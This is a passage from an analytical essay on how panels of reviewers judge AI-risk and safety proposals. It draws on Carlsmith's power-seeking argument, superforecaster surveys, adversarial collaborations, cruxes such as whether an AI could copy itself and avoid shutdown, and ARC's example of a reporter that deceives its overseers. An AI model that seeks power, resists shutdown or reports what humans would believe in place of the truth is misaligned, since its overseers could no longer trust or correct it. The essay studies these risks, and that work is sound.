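| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
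| Median | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% |

The reviewers' objections help explain the low numbers. Aschenbrenner expected powerful systems to take longer to arrive, and thought people could correct them fairly easily unless progress was very sudden or the systems deceived everyone for a long time. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that people would lose power permanently. The anonymous reviewer, a software engineer, expected early accidents to lead people to prevent larger ones.

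These nine reviews can produce very different group answers.

| Method | Group's probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Multiply the median for each premise | 9.6% |
| Median of the overall figures | 3.5% |
| Mean of the overall figures | 13.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds without Thorstad | 5.6% |

The highest answer is nearly ten times the lowest. The mean is high largely because of Kokotajlo, whose estimate makes up more than half of the total, while Thorstad's estimate of one in five million lowers the geometric mean of odds from 5.6% to 1.4%. A reader who learned only that "experts put the risk at 14%" or "experts put the risk at 1%" would badly misjudge how much these nine people disagree.

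The difference between 9.6% and 3.5% is a numerical example of the discursive dilemma. Seven of the nine reviewers gave at least one premise a probability of 50% or less, but they doubted different premises. The median for each premise leaves out much of this doubt, because most of the other reviewers found that premise more likely. Each reviewer's overall figure includes their doubt, so combining the group's views premise by premise makes it look more worried.

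The other three reviewers don't fit in the table. David Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, another anonymous reviewer skipped a premise and gave only limits for others, and Nate Soares used a shorter version of the argument. Their overall figures were 2%, less than 0.001% and at least 77%, respectively. Including them would lower the median only slightly, to about 2.8%.

Some objections don't belong to any one premise. The second anonymous reviewer thought the argument neglected links between catastrophes caused by AI systems and those caused by people misusing them. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI systems voluntarily. An editor who collected only the six percentages would have missed these objections.

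### Whether six steps make a risk look too small

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all worried that dividing the argument into steps had made Carlsmith's 5% estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares points out that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give each uncertain step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%, so the result depends mostly on how many steps the author chose. Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's estimate lies between these two figures.

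People call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which multiplied the probabilities of several stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how hard the fallacy can be to avoid. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the party convention, but many careful people would have hesitated to say 90%.

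The biggest source of error is probably a failure to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If AI is very hard to control, each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is easy to control, each has a 25% chance. Considered alone, each premise has a 60% chance. Multiplying 60% by itself six times gives about 5%, but the real chance that all six are true is

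0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.25⁶ ≈ 37%.

The mistake is giving every premise 60% without accounting for the earlier ones, not multiplying the probabilities. If the first premise is true, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the second premise should get 80%. By the sixth, the figure should be almost 95%.

Two reviewers' numbers suggest that this difficulty is real. Soares got 77% from a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument but only 69% from quick estimates for all six steps. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below the stated overall figure of 65%. However, both reviewers already believed the fallacy was real and thought the risk was high. The other eight reviewers in the table gave overall figures close to the product of their probabilities for the premises, but they may have calculated the overall figures that way, so this agreement doesn't settle the matter.

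Lifland objected that the argument leads readers to consider whether particular AI systems would take power, when the world is safe only if nobody ever builds a system that does. That could be hard to achieve with many developers, and very high probabilities for some premises might be justified even if they feel overconfident. Soares likewise thought survival could require several things to go right. For example, someone might give a 50% chance to having 20 years to prepare, 75% to alignment being fairly easy, and 60% to researchers being careful and competent. If survival needs all three, its chance is 22.5%.

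Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several separate things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny, and a forecaster shouldn't raise the estimate just to avoid the fallacy. An author should divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie and look for causes that link the steps. Carlsmith agreed that sudden progress in AI could be one such cause, but saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives. Carlsmith also doubted that the six premises left out many routes to catastrophe.

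A proposal's defender can make a risk look negligible by adding more steps that the risk depends on. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that an argument can err in the other direction when any one of several things is enough to establish its conclusion. If someone lists six independent ways for the checker to fail and gives each a "reasonable" 50%, the checker's overall chance of failing comes out at 98%. A critic can therefore make a proposal look hopeless by listing more ways for it to fail.

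Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust a product of six middling probabilities, but we can't use it to work out how far to raise the answer. Comparing the product with a direct estimate shows when a person's numbers are inconsistent. Another useful check is to write out the case for the opposite conclusion as a series of necessary steps. If the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe multiply to 5% and those of the steps to survival multiply to 22.5%, either some of the numbers are wrong or both lists left something out.

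### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to review the same argument. They worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table shows their final medians beside Carlsmith's original figures.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
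| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were about twice as likely as Carlsmith did. They expected powerful AI to be hard to align, but they also expected people to stop it before it did much damage. The overall estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show this on their own.

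Their overall figure is five times the product of their medians. The nine earlier reviewers' median overall figure, by contrast, was lower than the product of their medians. The gap might be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the survey included a direct question to the superforecasters about whether their own estimates showed it. But a gap like this can also appear when every individual's numbers are consistent. If most people think a premise is unlikely, and the few who think it likely are different people for each premise, the product of the medians will be lower than the typical overall figure. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

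Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' estimates. Carlsmith hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and it wasn't clear how far to trust their forecasts on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. Carlsmith had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower, and saw the last premise as more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

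The point about ethics is fair but explains little of the disagreement. If the superforecasters had given the last premise 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of their probabilities would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their doubts about disempowerment matter much more. Carlsmith's worry about long-range forecasts is stronger. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, although that didn't show whose long-range views were right. Carlsmith did become somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate, reasoning that if a higher figure from the superforecasters would have been a reason to raise it, a lower one was a reason to reduce it.

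### What a panel should write down

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are unusually useful because anyone can redo the arithmetic. The editor should publish each reviewer's judgements on A, B and C along with their overall verdict, so that readers can check the results. Medians for each claim would hide that the objections come from three different people.

If the reviewers give probabilities, they should estimate how likely B is if A is true, and how likely C is if A and B are both true. Each reviewer should also estimate the chance that the whole proposal will work before anyone multiplies the answers. Answers of 80%, 70% and 90% for the three claims multiply to about 50%, so a reviewer who gives the whole proposal only 20% may have an objection that the list leaves out. The form therefore needs a space for objections to the list itself.

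Along with the chosen rule's result, the editor should report what at least one other rule would have given and which reviewers affect the result most. In the checker's case, readers would see that the two votes disagree and that the verdict on the proposal would change if any one of the three critics changed sides.

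## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Publishing every reviewer's judgements shows readers where the disagreement lies, but Reviewers 2 and 4 will still disagree about claim B. They could try to settle it through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views agree on a test of their dispute and then run a joint study. This is also a good way to check the different-conditions reading, because both sides have to say what they expect, and under what conditions, before they see the result.

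### From rival predictions to a joint paper

A typical collaboration has five steps:

1. Each side writes down what it predicts.
2. The two sides look for a test on which their predictions differ, and agree on what each possible result would mean.
3. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust.
4. They run the test, or let neutral researchers run it.
5. They publish the result together, with separate comments if they still disagree about what it means.

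Step 2 is usually the hardest. To test claim B, Reviewers 2 and 4 could give the checker 100 faulty reports by the first model and 100 equally faulty reports by people. They need the reports by people for comparison, because a checker that misses many of the model's faults could either share the model's blind spots or be bad at finding faults of any kind, which is Reviewer 1's objection. Reviewer 4 expects the checker to miss about the same share of faults in both sets, while Reviewer 2 expects it to miss far more of the model's. They might agree that a gap of under 10 percentage points would support the weaker version of claim B, a gap of over 25 points would defeat it, and anything in between would call for a second test. They would also have to agree on who decides whether two faults are equally serious.

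Besides settling arguments, the arbiter helps run the project. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, three of them as arbiters. The arbiters described pausing heated meetings, moving the two sides into separate email threads, and chasing busy people to meet deadlines. One analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favour anyone.

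### Kahneman's case for the method

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the normal way of conducting scientific disputes "angry science". A critic caricatures the other side's position, refutes its weakest argument and declares the whole position destroyed. The other side then replies without conceding anything. Kahneman disliked this so much that he stopped answering hostile papers, and he proposed that opponents do research together instead.

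Kahneman didn't expect adversarial collaboration to change many minds. He joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain an unwelcome result. Decades earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would within minutes find an explanation that saved the theory. He did the same when she finally designed a test of his view and it went against him.

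Kahneman explains this by saying that people reason forwards before a result and backwards after it. Beforehand, Treisman could have escaped the prediction only by thinking of an extra assumption, which a good test makes hard to find. Once she knew the result, she could work back from it to a slightly altered theory. Under the protocol Kahneman later published, both sides therefore accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment. The arbiter also keeps the records, because people argue afterwards about exactly what they predicted.

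Adversarial collaboration rarely persuades anyone, so it may not seem worth the work. Kahneman's best reason for it is that it improves the design of experiments. Researchers choose experiments that they expect to support their view, often without noticing, so two camps can each build up a long record of successes. An adversary pushes for experiments that might go against them. In all three of Kahneman's own collaborations that involved new experiments, both sides made predictions that failed. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was likely and desirable, since neither side was going to concede anyway. These failures support the half-right heuristic less than they seem to, because two people can both be wrong without either having part of the truth.

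Another of Kahneman's collaborations, with Gary Klein, fits the different-conditions reading much better. Klein, who described the premortem, admired experts' intuition, while Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong. Both clearly had good examples, so they asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. After six or seven years of discussion, they agreed on three conditions. Their tastes hardly changed, and Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules causing stupid mistakes, as Kahneman did stories about smug experts failing.

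### Finding the condition that matters

Psychologists had tried the method before Kahneman named it. *It was science at its best*, a column in TIP, a magazine for organisational psychologists, describes a study that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published in 1988. Latham's experiments had suggested that people perform just as well when someone assigns them a goal as when they help to set it, while Erez's had suggested that helping to set it makes people more committed and improves their performance. Locke mediated between them.

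Latham and Erez first reviewed each other's studies and listed the differences that might explain the conflict. Erez had used group discussions and less important tasks, and had worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States or Canada. Some of her participants had also set their own goals before receiving different ones, which may have annoyed them. Latham's experimenters had thanked people and told them in a friendly way that the goal was difficult but attainable, whereas Erez's had only told them what score to reach and how long they had.

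They then designed four experiments together. Goals that an experimenter assigned supportively and with a reason, which they called "tell and sell", worked as well as goals that people helped to set. This suggests that the curt instructions had made assigned goals look less effective than they can be. Most of the other differences had little or no effect, or affected commitment but not performance. Latham and Erez still disagreed about some points, and each wrote a comment on the findings.

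The instructions would have been easy to miss, because neither researcher's published articles included the full text of them. The same could happen with the checker. If the trial's instructions stated that each report contained a fault, and a laboratory's everyday instructions don't, Reviewers 2 and 4 could both be reporting the checker's performance correctly. But Latham and Erez also considered several plausible conditions that turned out not to explain their dispute. So when an editor notices that two reviewers had different conditions in mind, that difference is only a possible explanation for their disagreement.

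A better-known case is about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that it rises only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000, and that each doubling of income was associated with about the same gain. Kahneman and Deaton used about 450,000 answers to a daily telephone poll, which asked yes-or-no questions about the day before. Killingsworth used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, whom he prompted on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

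In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for both patterns in Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Before the analysis, they guessed that the levelling-off might apply only to an unhappy minority, so they ranked the people in each income band by happiness and measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at different points in the ranking.

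| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% from the bottom | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15% from the bottom | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20% from the bottom | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 30% from the bottom | 1.33 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000, with no clear change after that. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a high income may not relieve grief, heartbreak or depression. For people nearer the middle, happiness kept rising at about the same rate. For the happiest, it rose faster above $100,000, which nobody had predicted.

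They also worked out how each side had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton's questions were so easy for contented people to answer positively that high earners averaged 89% of the maximum score for good feelings. The questions could separate unhappy people from the rest, but not fairly happy people from very happy ones, yet Kahneman and Deaton used them to draw conclusions about happiness in general. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the flat part.

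This is probably the clearest success for the different-conditions reading, partly because the researchers proposed the condition before the analysis. If they had compromised by halving the slope above $100,000, the result, about 0.6, would have been too steep for the saddest people and too shallow for most others. Killingsworth's claim about average happiness held up, while Kahneman and Deaton's claim, which was about everyone, now applies to a fifth of people at most. The effects are also small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households earning $15,000 and those earning $250,000. Killingsworth and colleagues say they were lucky to find such a close match between two studies.

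### A test that went badly for both theories

The largest of these projects, which tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, had a less tidy result. In *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when a burst of activity broadcasts information about it across the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays an important role. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how much a network of neurons influences itself, and the network that matters is probably mostly towards the back of the brain.

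Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to choose the predictions, the methods and the pass marks. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. The neutral researchers then ran the tests and kept the supporters out of data collection and analysis. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while recording their brain activity with one of three methods.

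*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that each theory got some things right and failed on something central.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex showed the kind of picture, but little or nothing about which way it faced | The back of the brain showed both |
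| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but not when it vanished, although the theory predicts a response at both moments | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but information about which way a face was turned soon faded |
| Which areas work together? | The agreed measure found no support, though a later analysis found some | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back didn't appear |

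Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the missing response in the prefrontal cortex. The main analysis found the predicted pattern in none of the 655 electrodes there, but found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The missing synchrony is a little easier to attribute to limited measurements, because few of the electrodes inside patients' brains were in the areas where researchers most needed them.

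Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict, and each side wrote its own interpretation. Supporters of either theory can also keep its mathematical core and revise their claim about where in the brain it applies. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the same data.

Each theory seems to have a serious weakness of its own, and a third theory might turn out better than either. The different-conditions reading doesn't fit this case, because both theories were tested on the same people looking at the same pictures. A similar result for a safety proposal would be bad even if neither side came out ahead, because two rival arguments for relying on the checker could both fail and leave the laboratory without a reason to use it.

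### How often both sides turn out partly right

Isch and colleagues' survey covers 13 projects and 29 participants. When asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, roughly ten participants (34%) described some change, seven (24%) described none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. One participant said the studies had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does. Another thought that people rarely change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". An arbiter said that both sides tended to be a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts, which is almost exactly the different-conditions reading.

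Most participants found adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project but thought the research was better. Serious conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 participants would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

But no participant said that the results favoured their opponent. If half of the disputes had produced a clear winner, and losers had been as likely as winners to respond and answer honestly, about a quarter of the participants should have said so. Either clear winners are very rare, or the losers didn't reply or didn't think they had lost. Five participants complained that their adversaries had not changed their minds enough, so at least some of them thought there had been a loser.

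The sample could easily under-represent projects in which one side was simply wrong. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, nearly all of which had led to a joint paper or were close to one. They had found one project that broke down, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Suppose, for example, that 100 pairs of rivals start a project, and that both sides are partly right in 50 pairs and one side is simply wrong in the other 50. If 80% of the first group finish but only 30% of the second, then 40 + 15 = 55 projects reach publication. Both sides are partly right in 40 of those 55, or 73%, compared with 50% of all the projects that started.

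The selection probably begins earlier than that, because people who suspect that their theory is weak have good reason to refuse the invitation. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of such theories instead. Collaborators also have to agree on the wording of a joint paper, and everyone can accept the conclusion that both sides were partly right. Surveying those same people doesn't remove the bias. So the survey is good evidence that collaborations often uncover conditions that matter, but weak evidence that most disputes have such conditions.

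An outside judge could score the results instead. In *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations*, Schimmack (2026) complains that such projects tend to end with a call for more research, and proposes that AI should declare a winner because it has no stake in the result. The blog post tests this on an online argument about a statistical method that Schimmack had helped develop. ChatGPT wrote a mock football report that gave Schimmack a 5–4 win over the critic, Erik van Zwet.

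This is a single demonstration, in which ChatGPT scored an ordinary online dispute with no agreed test. Schimmack was a party to the dispute and had requested the verdict himself. ChatGPT addressed him as "you", told him not to reply again, and invited him to bring any new simulations back to it first, which is odd for a referee. A fairer trial would use completed collaborations, hide which side requested the verdict, and check whether several models and some human experts gave the same scores. Without such a trial, there is no reliable count of how often both sides are partly right.

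### Looking for cruxes in a dispute about AI risk

People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity can't settle the question by experiment, but they can look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters ended its earlier tournament far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

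The project had 22 participants. Eleven were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

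| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has severe effects of a broader kind within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

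All of these figures are medians. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but even that overstates the effect of the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first claim on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

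The last row of the table suggests that the groups differ more about when a catastrophe would happen than about whether one would. Part of the dispute would then fit the different-conditions reading, with one group right about this century and the other right about a longer period. But the question in that row covered 1,000 years instead of about 77, and it also included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The medians don't show which change brought the groups' answers closer together. The groups also still disagree about this century, and at most one of them can be right about that.

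#### What makes a good crux

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a *convergent crux* if two people can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a *divergent crux* if they can expect to disagree more. The test of shared blind spots could be a convergent crux for Reviewers 2 and 4, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal works, before the test | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
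| Chance that the checker passes the test | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Chance that the proposal works if the checker passes | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
| Chance that the proposal works if the checker fails | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

Each reviewer's figures are consistent. For Reviewer 2, 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%, and for Reviewer 4, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. Whatever the result, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 60 points to 20.

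The gap between their estimates shrinks on average because they expect different results. If they had both given the checker the same chance of passing, they could not have expected the test to bring them closer. Each person's present estimate is the average of their estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance they give each result. If both people use the same weights, the average of the two later gaps can't be smaller than the present gap. They can still both learn a great deal from the test, but it won't settle which of them was right.

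The AI-risk project probably found only weak cruxes partly because experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament had often agreed about AI in the near future while disagreeing about extinction. People who expect the same things by 2030 can't learn much about who is right by waiting until 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

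Some questions mattered more to individuals. For at least half of each group, the best question was 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a concerned person who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% might drop to about 6% if the unlikely answer came up and rise to about 30% otherwise.

#### Why each group wanted different evidence

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that demonstrably seek power in harmful ways. This makes sense if the groups doubt different parts of the argument. Someone who already believes that a hostile AI could kill everyone will want to know whether researchers can prevent AI from becoming hostile, but news about alignment won't be very relevant to someone who thinks killing everyone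 would be extremely hard. Popular topics of argument, such as the economic effects of AI over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both groups.

The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

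Readers disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because history can't support them. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The second reader has a point, though those records come mostly from questions about the near future.

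For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether others in their own group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but people could also be conforming. Either way, an editor who wants to persuade a whole group might do well to start with the members the others trust.

### Using language models to organise the dispute

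Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration comes before any data are collected, while the two sides establish what they disagree about. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models for this stage. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures, and the two sides disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

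The models extracted the rival claims, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers then improved the drafts, preregistered their plans and ran two experiments. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People generally overestimated the size of the minority, and more so when it was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

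This outcome is unusual because the camps moved closer together and because, on the question of extra overestimation, one answer was simply right. But Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of settling disputes. The camps might have converged just as much without the models, because the question was narrow and the experiments gave a clear answer.

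For the checker, a model could read all five reviews and draft a list of claims on which Reviewers 2 and 4 expect different results. The two reviewers would then correct the draft, which is easier than writing the list together from scratch. They should not use the checker or the first model for this, because if those models share a blind spot, they may also fail to suggest the test that would reveal it.

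### Which safety disputes could end in a joint test

According to Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration*, Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both the survey and the AI-risk study, expects the method to be most useful in a "murky middle", where conditions for testing theories are less than ideal but not hopeless. Several disputes about safety proposals fit that description because they concern existing systems and the two sides expect different results that they could observe within months.

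| Dispute about the checker | A test both sides might accept | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two models share blind spots? | Compare how often the checker misses the first model's faults and people's faults | Whether the answer holds for later models |
| Does the checker catch faults that people miss? | Use old reports whose faults came to light only when a later experiment or computer-checked proof exposed them | Faults that nobody has found yet |
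| Is the cost bearable? | Time skilled people for a month as they resolve the checker's alarms | How much money the extra safety is worth |
| Will the checker work on the models of two years from now? | Record predictions now and repeat the tests on each new model | Sudden changes in how models behave |

The reviewers could also use these tests to check whether each of them is right under different conditions. Before seeing any results, each would predict the checker's performance separately for routine and theoretical reports. If Reviewer 4 was right about routine reports and Reviewer 2 about theoretical ones, the laboratory could use the checker only for routine work. If Reviewer 2 was right about both, Reviewer 4 could not defend claim B afterwards by proposing a new condition under which it holds.

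Disputes about future models are harder to settle. The reviewers could run the same test on several past generations of models and predict whether the blind spots overlap more as the models improve. That would be useful evidence against someone who expects a steady trend, but it would not answer Nate Soares's worry about a sudden break, because he would expect a good record before that point too. A dispute over an objection like his may have no fair test until it is too late to use the answer. A test also cannot settle how much safety is worth, though it can show whether that is all Reviewers 3 and 4 disagree about.

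Time is also a problem. The consciousness project took more than two years from the published protocol to the results, and a company that wants to release a model won't wait that long. The checker tests are much smaller and might take weeks. Timing the alarms would take the least work, and if the result persuaded Reviewer 3, the panel's vote would change from three-to-two against the proposal to three-to-two in favour. But the editor should test for shared blind spots first, because a cheap checker that misses the same faults as the first model is not worth having.

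## How alignment proposals and safety arguments have been reviewed

A joint test needs a system to run on, but many alignment proposals are meant for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so their critics have had to work with imagined cases. For existing systems, critics have mostly reviewed documents in which a company argues that its models are safe enough.

### A builder and a breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, built its research around imagined cases. A *builder* proposes a way to train an AI system, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad system. The builder then changes the proposal or argues that the situation couldn't arise, and the process repeats. One person can play both parts. Christiano has described spending much of his time looking for the best arguments that ARC's own plans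 will fail.

ARC set out the method in December 2021, in a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. This is the problem of getting an AI system to report what its internal predictions contain, including things people can't see for themselves. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system's predictions might reflect the theft while the people see nothing wrong. The exchange starts roughly like this:

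1. The builder proposes training a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions about the diamond. The training uses only cases where people are sure of the right answer.
2. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. In every training case that is also the right answer, so the training can't tell this reporter from an honest one.
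3. The builder proposes choosing the simplest reporter that passes, in the hope that an honest one is simplest.
4. The breaker replies that if the system's internal predictions are complicated enough, imitating a person could be simpler than translating them.

The builder's first proposal fails at step 2 because it was supposed to produce an honest reporter in every case, and one case where it might not is enough to refute that claim, however many people like the proposal. The breaker's reputation doesn't matter either, because anyone can follow the breaker's reasoning.

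A single counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim is about all cases. If the proposer of the checker had said that it catches *every* serious fault, Reviewer 1 could refute the claim with one missed fault, whatever the other four verdicts were. A claim that it catches 95% of serious faults could still be true even if the checker missed that fault and many others.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals about the diamond problem. It received 197, gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and gave another 24 an honourable mention and $1,000. In its published results, ARC sorted the main proposals into families and described counterexamples to each family. Many entrants had independently thought of similar ideas, most of which ARC had already considered, so it could efficiently answer a whole group of proposals with one counterexample. Entrants also learn from a counterexample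 what a better version would have to withstand, which they couldn't learn from a score of 4 out of 10.

The method sets a *worst-case* standard, under which the breaker's situation must be possible but needn't be likely. Researchers can use it to discard weak ideas quickly without arguing about how the future will go. It doesn't suit a funder choosing between two imperfect plans, because both may have counterexamples and the funder needs to know which is more likely to work.

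The process also depends on a few people's judgement. ARC's staff decided which situations were coherent enough to count, and an entrant who disagreed could not appeal to another panel. If a proposal survives, that shows only that the breakers who looked at it did not break it.

### When critic and author disagree about what a plan is for

In July 2022, Nate Soares published a critique of several research plans, including ARC's. He complained that most of the plans neglected what he calls the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that he expects to break alignment. Several of the researchers replied in the comments, but few claimed that their plans would handle that jump.

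Some replied that Soares had misunderstood what their work was for. A researcher at ARC wrote that its work on latent knowledge was meant as one part of a solution, not as a way to address the sharp left turn. The researcher added that ARC explicitly did not rely on asking an AI system whether it was being deceptive, since the system might not know. A researcher who co-wrote a paper on truthful AI said that training a system to be truthful was never a plan for solving the central problems of alignment, and that the paper was partly about governance. John Wentworth, who studies how AI systems represent abstract concepts, said that Soares had described an idea that once came up in conversation and that Wentworth had never spent much time on.

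Others accepted Soares's description of the plans but not his premise. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that the plans he considered didn't engage much with a sharp left turn, mainly because he thought one was unlikely. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Soares's general view a probability of perhaps 20%. He said he could see why Soares was worried but not why Soares was so confident.

These replies don't answer much of the critique. If the authors say that their plans don't deal with a sudden jump in abilities, Soares was right about the omission, though the authors were also right that a plan can be useful without solving everything. How much the omission matters depends on how likely the jump is. Shah said he cared a lot about settling that question but had found it hard to understand why Soares was so sure. A critic who thinks the jump is nearly certain will regard most of this research as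 irrelevant, while someone who gives it a 20% chance might want a fifth of the field to work on the problem.

Part of the confusion was avoidable. Soares wrote much of his critique as imaginary conversations with the researchers, and one reader complained that he should have quoted their published work, a flaw Soares had acknowledged in the piece. An editor could prevent this by having each author correct the critic's summary before the critic attacks it. In the checker example, that would mean asking the proposer whether the checker is meant to work on the models of two years from now before Reviewer 1 objects that it won't.

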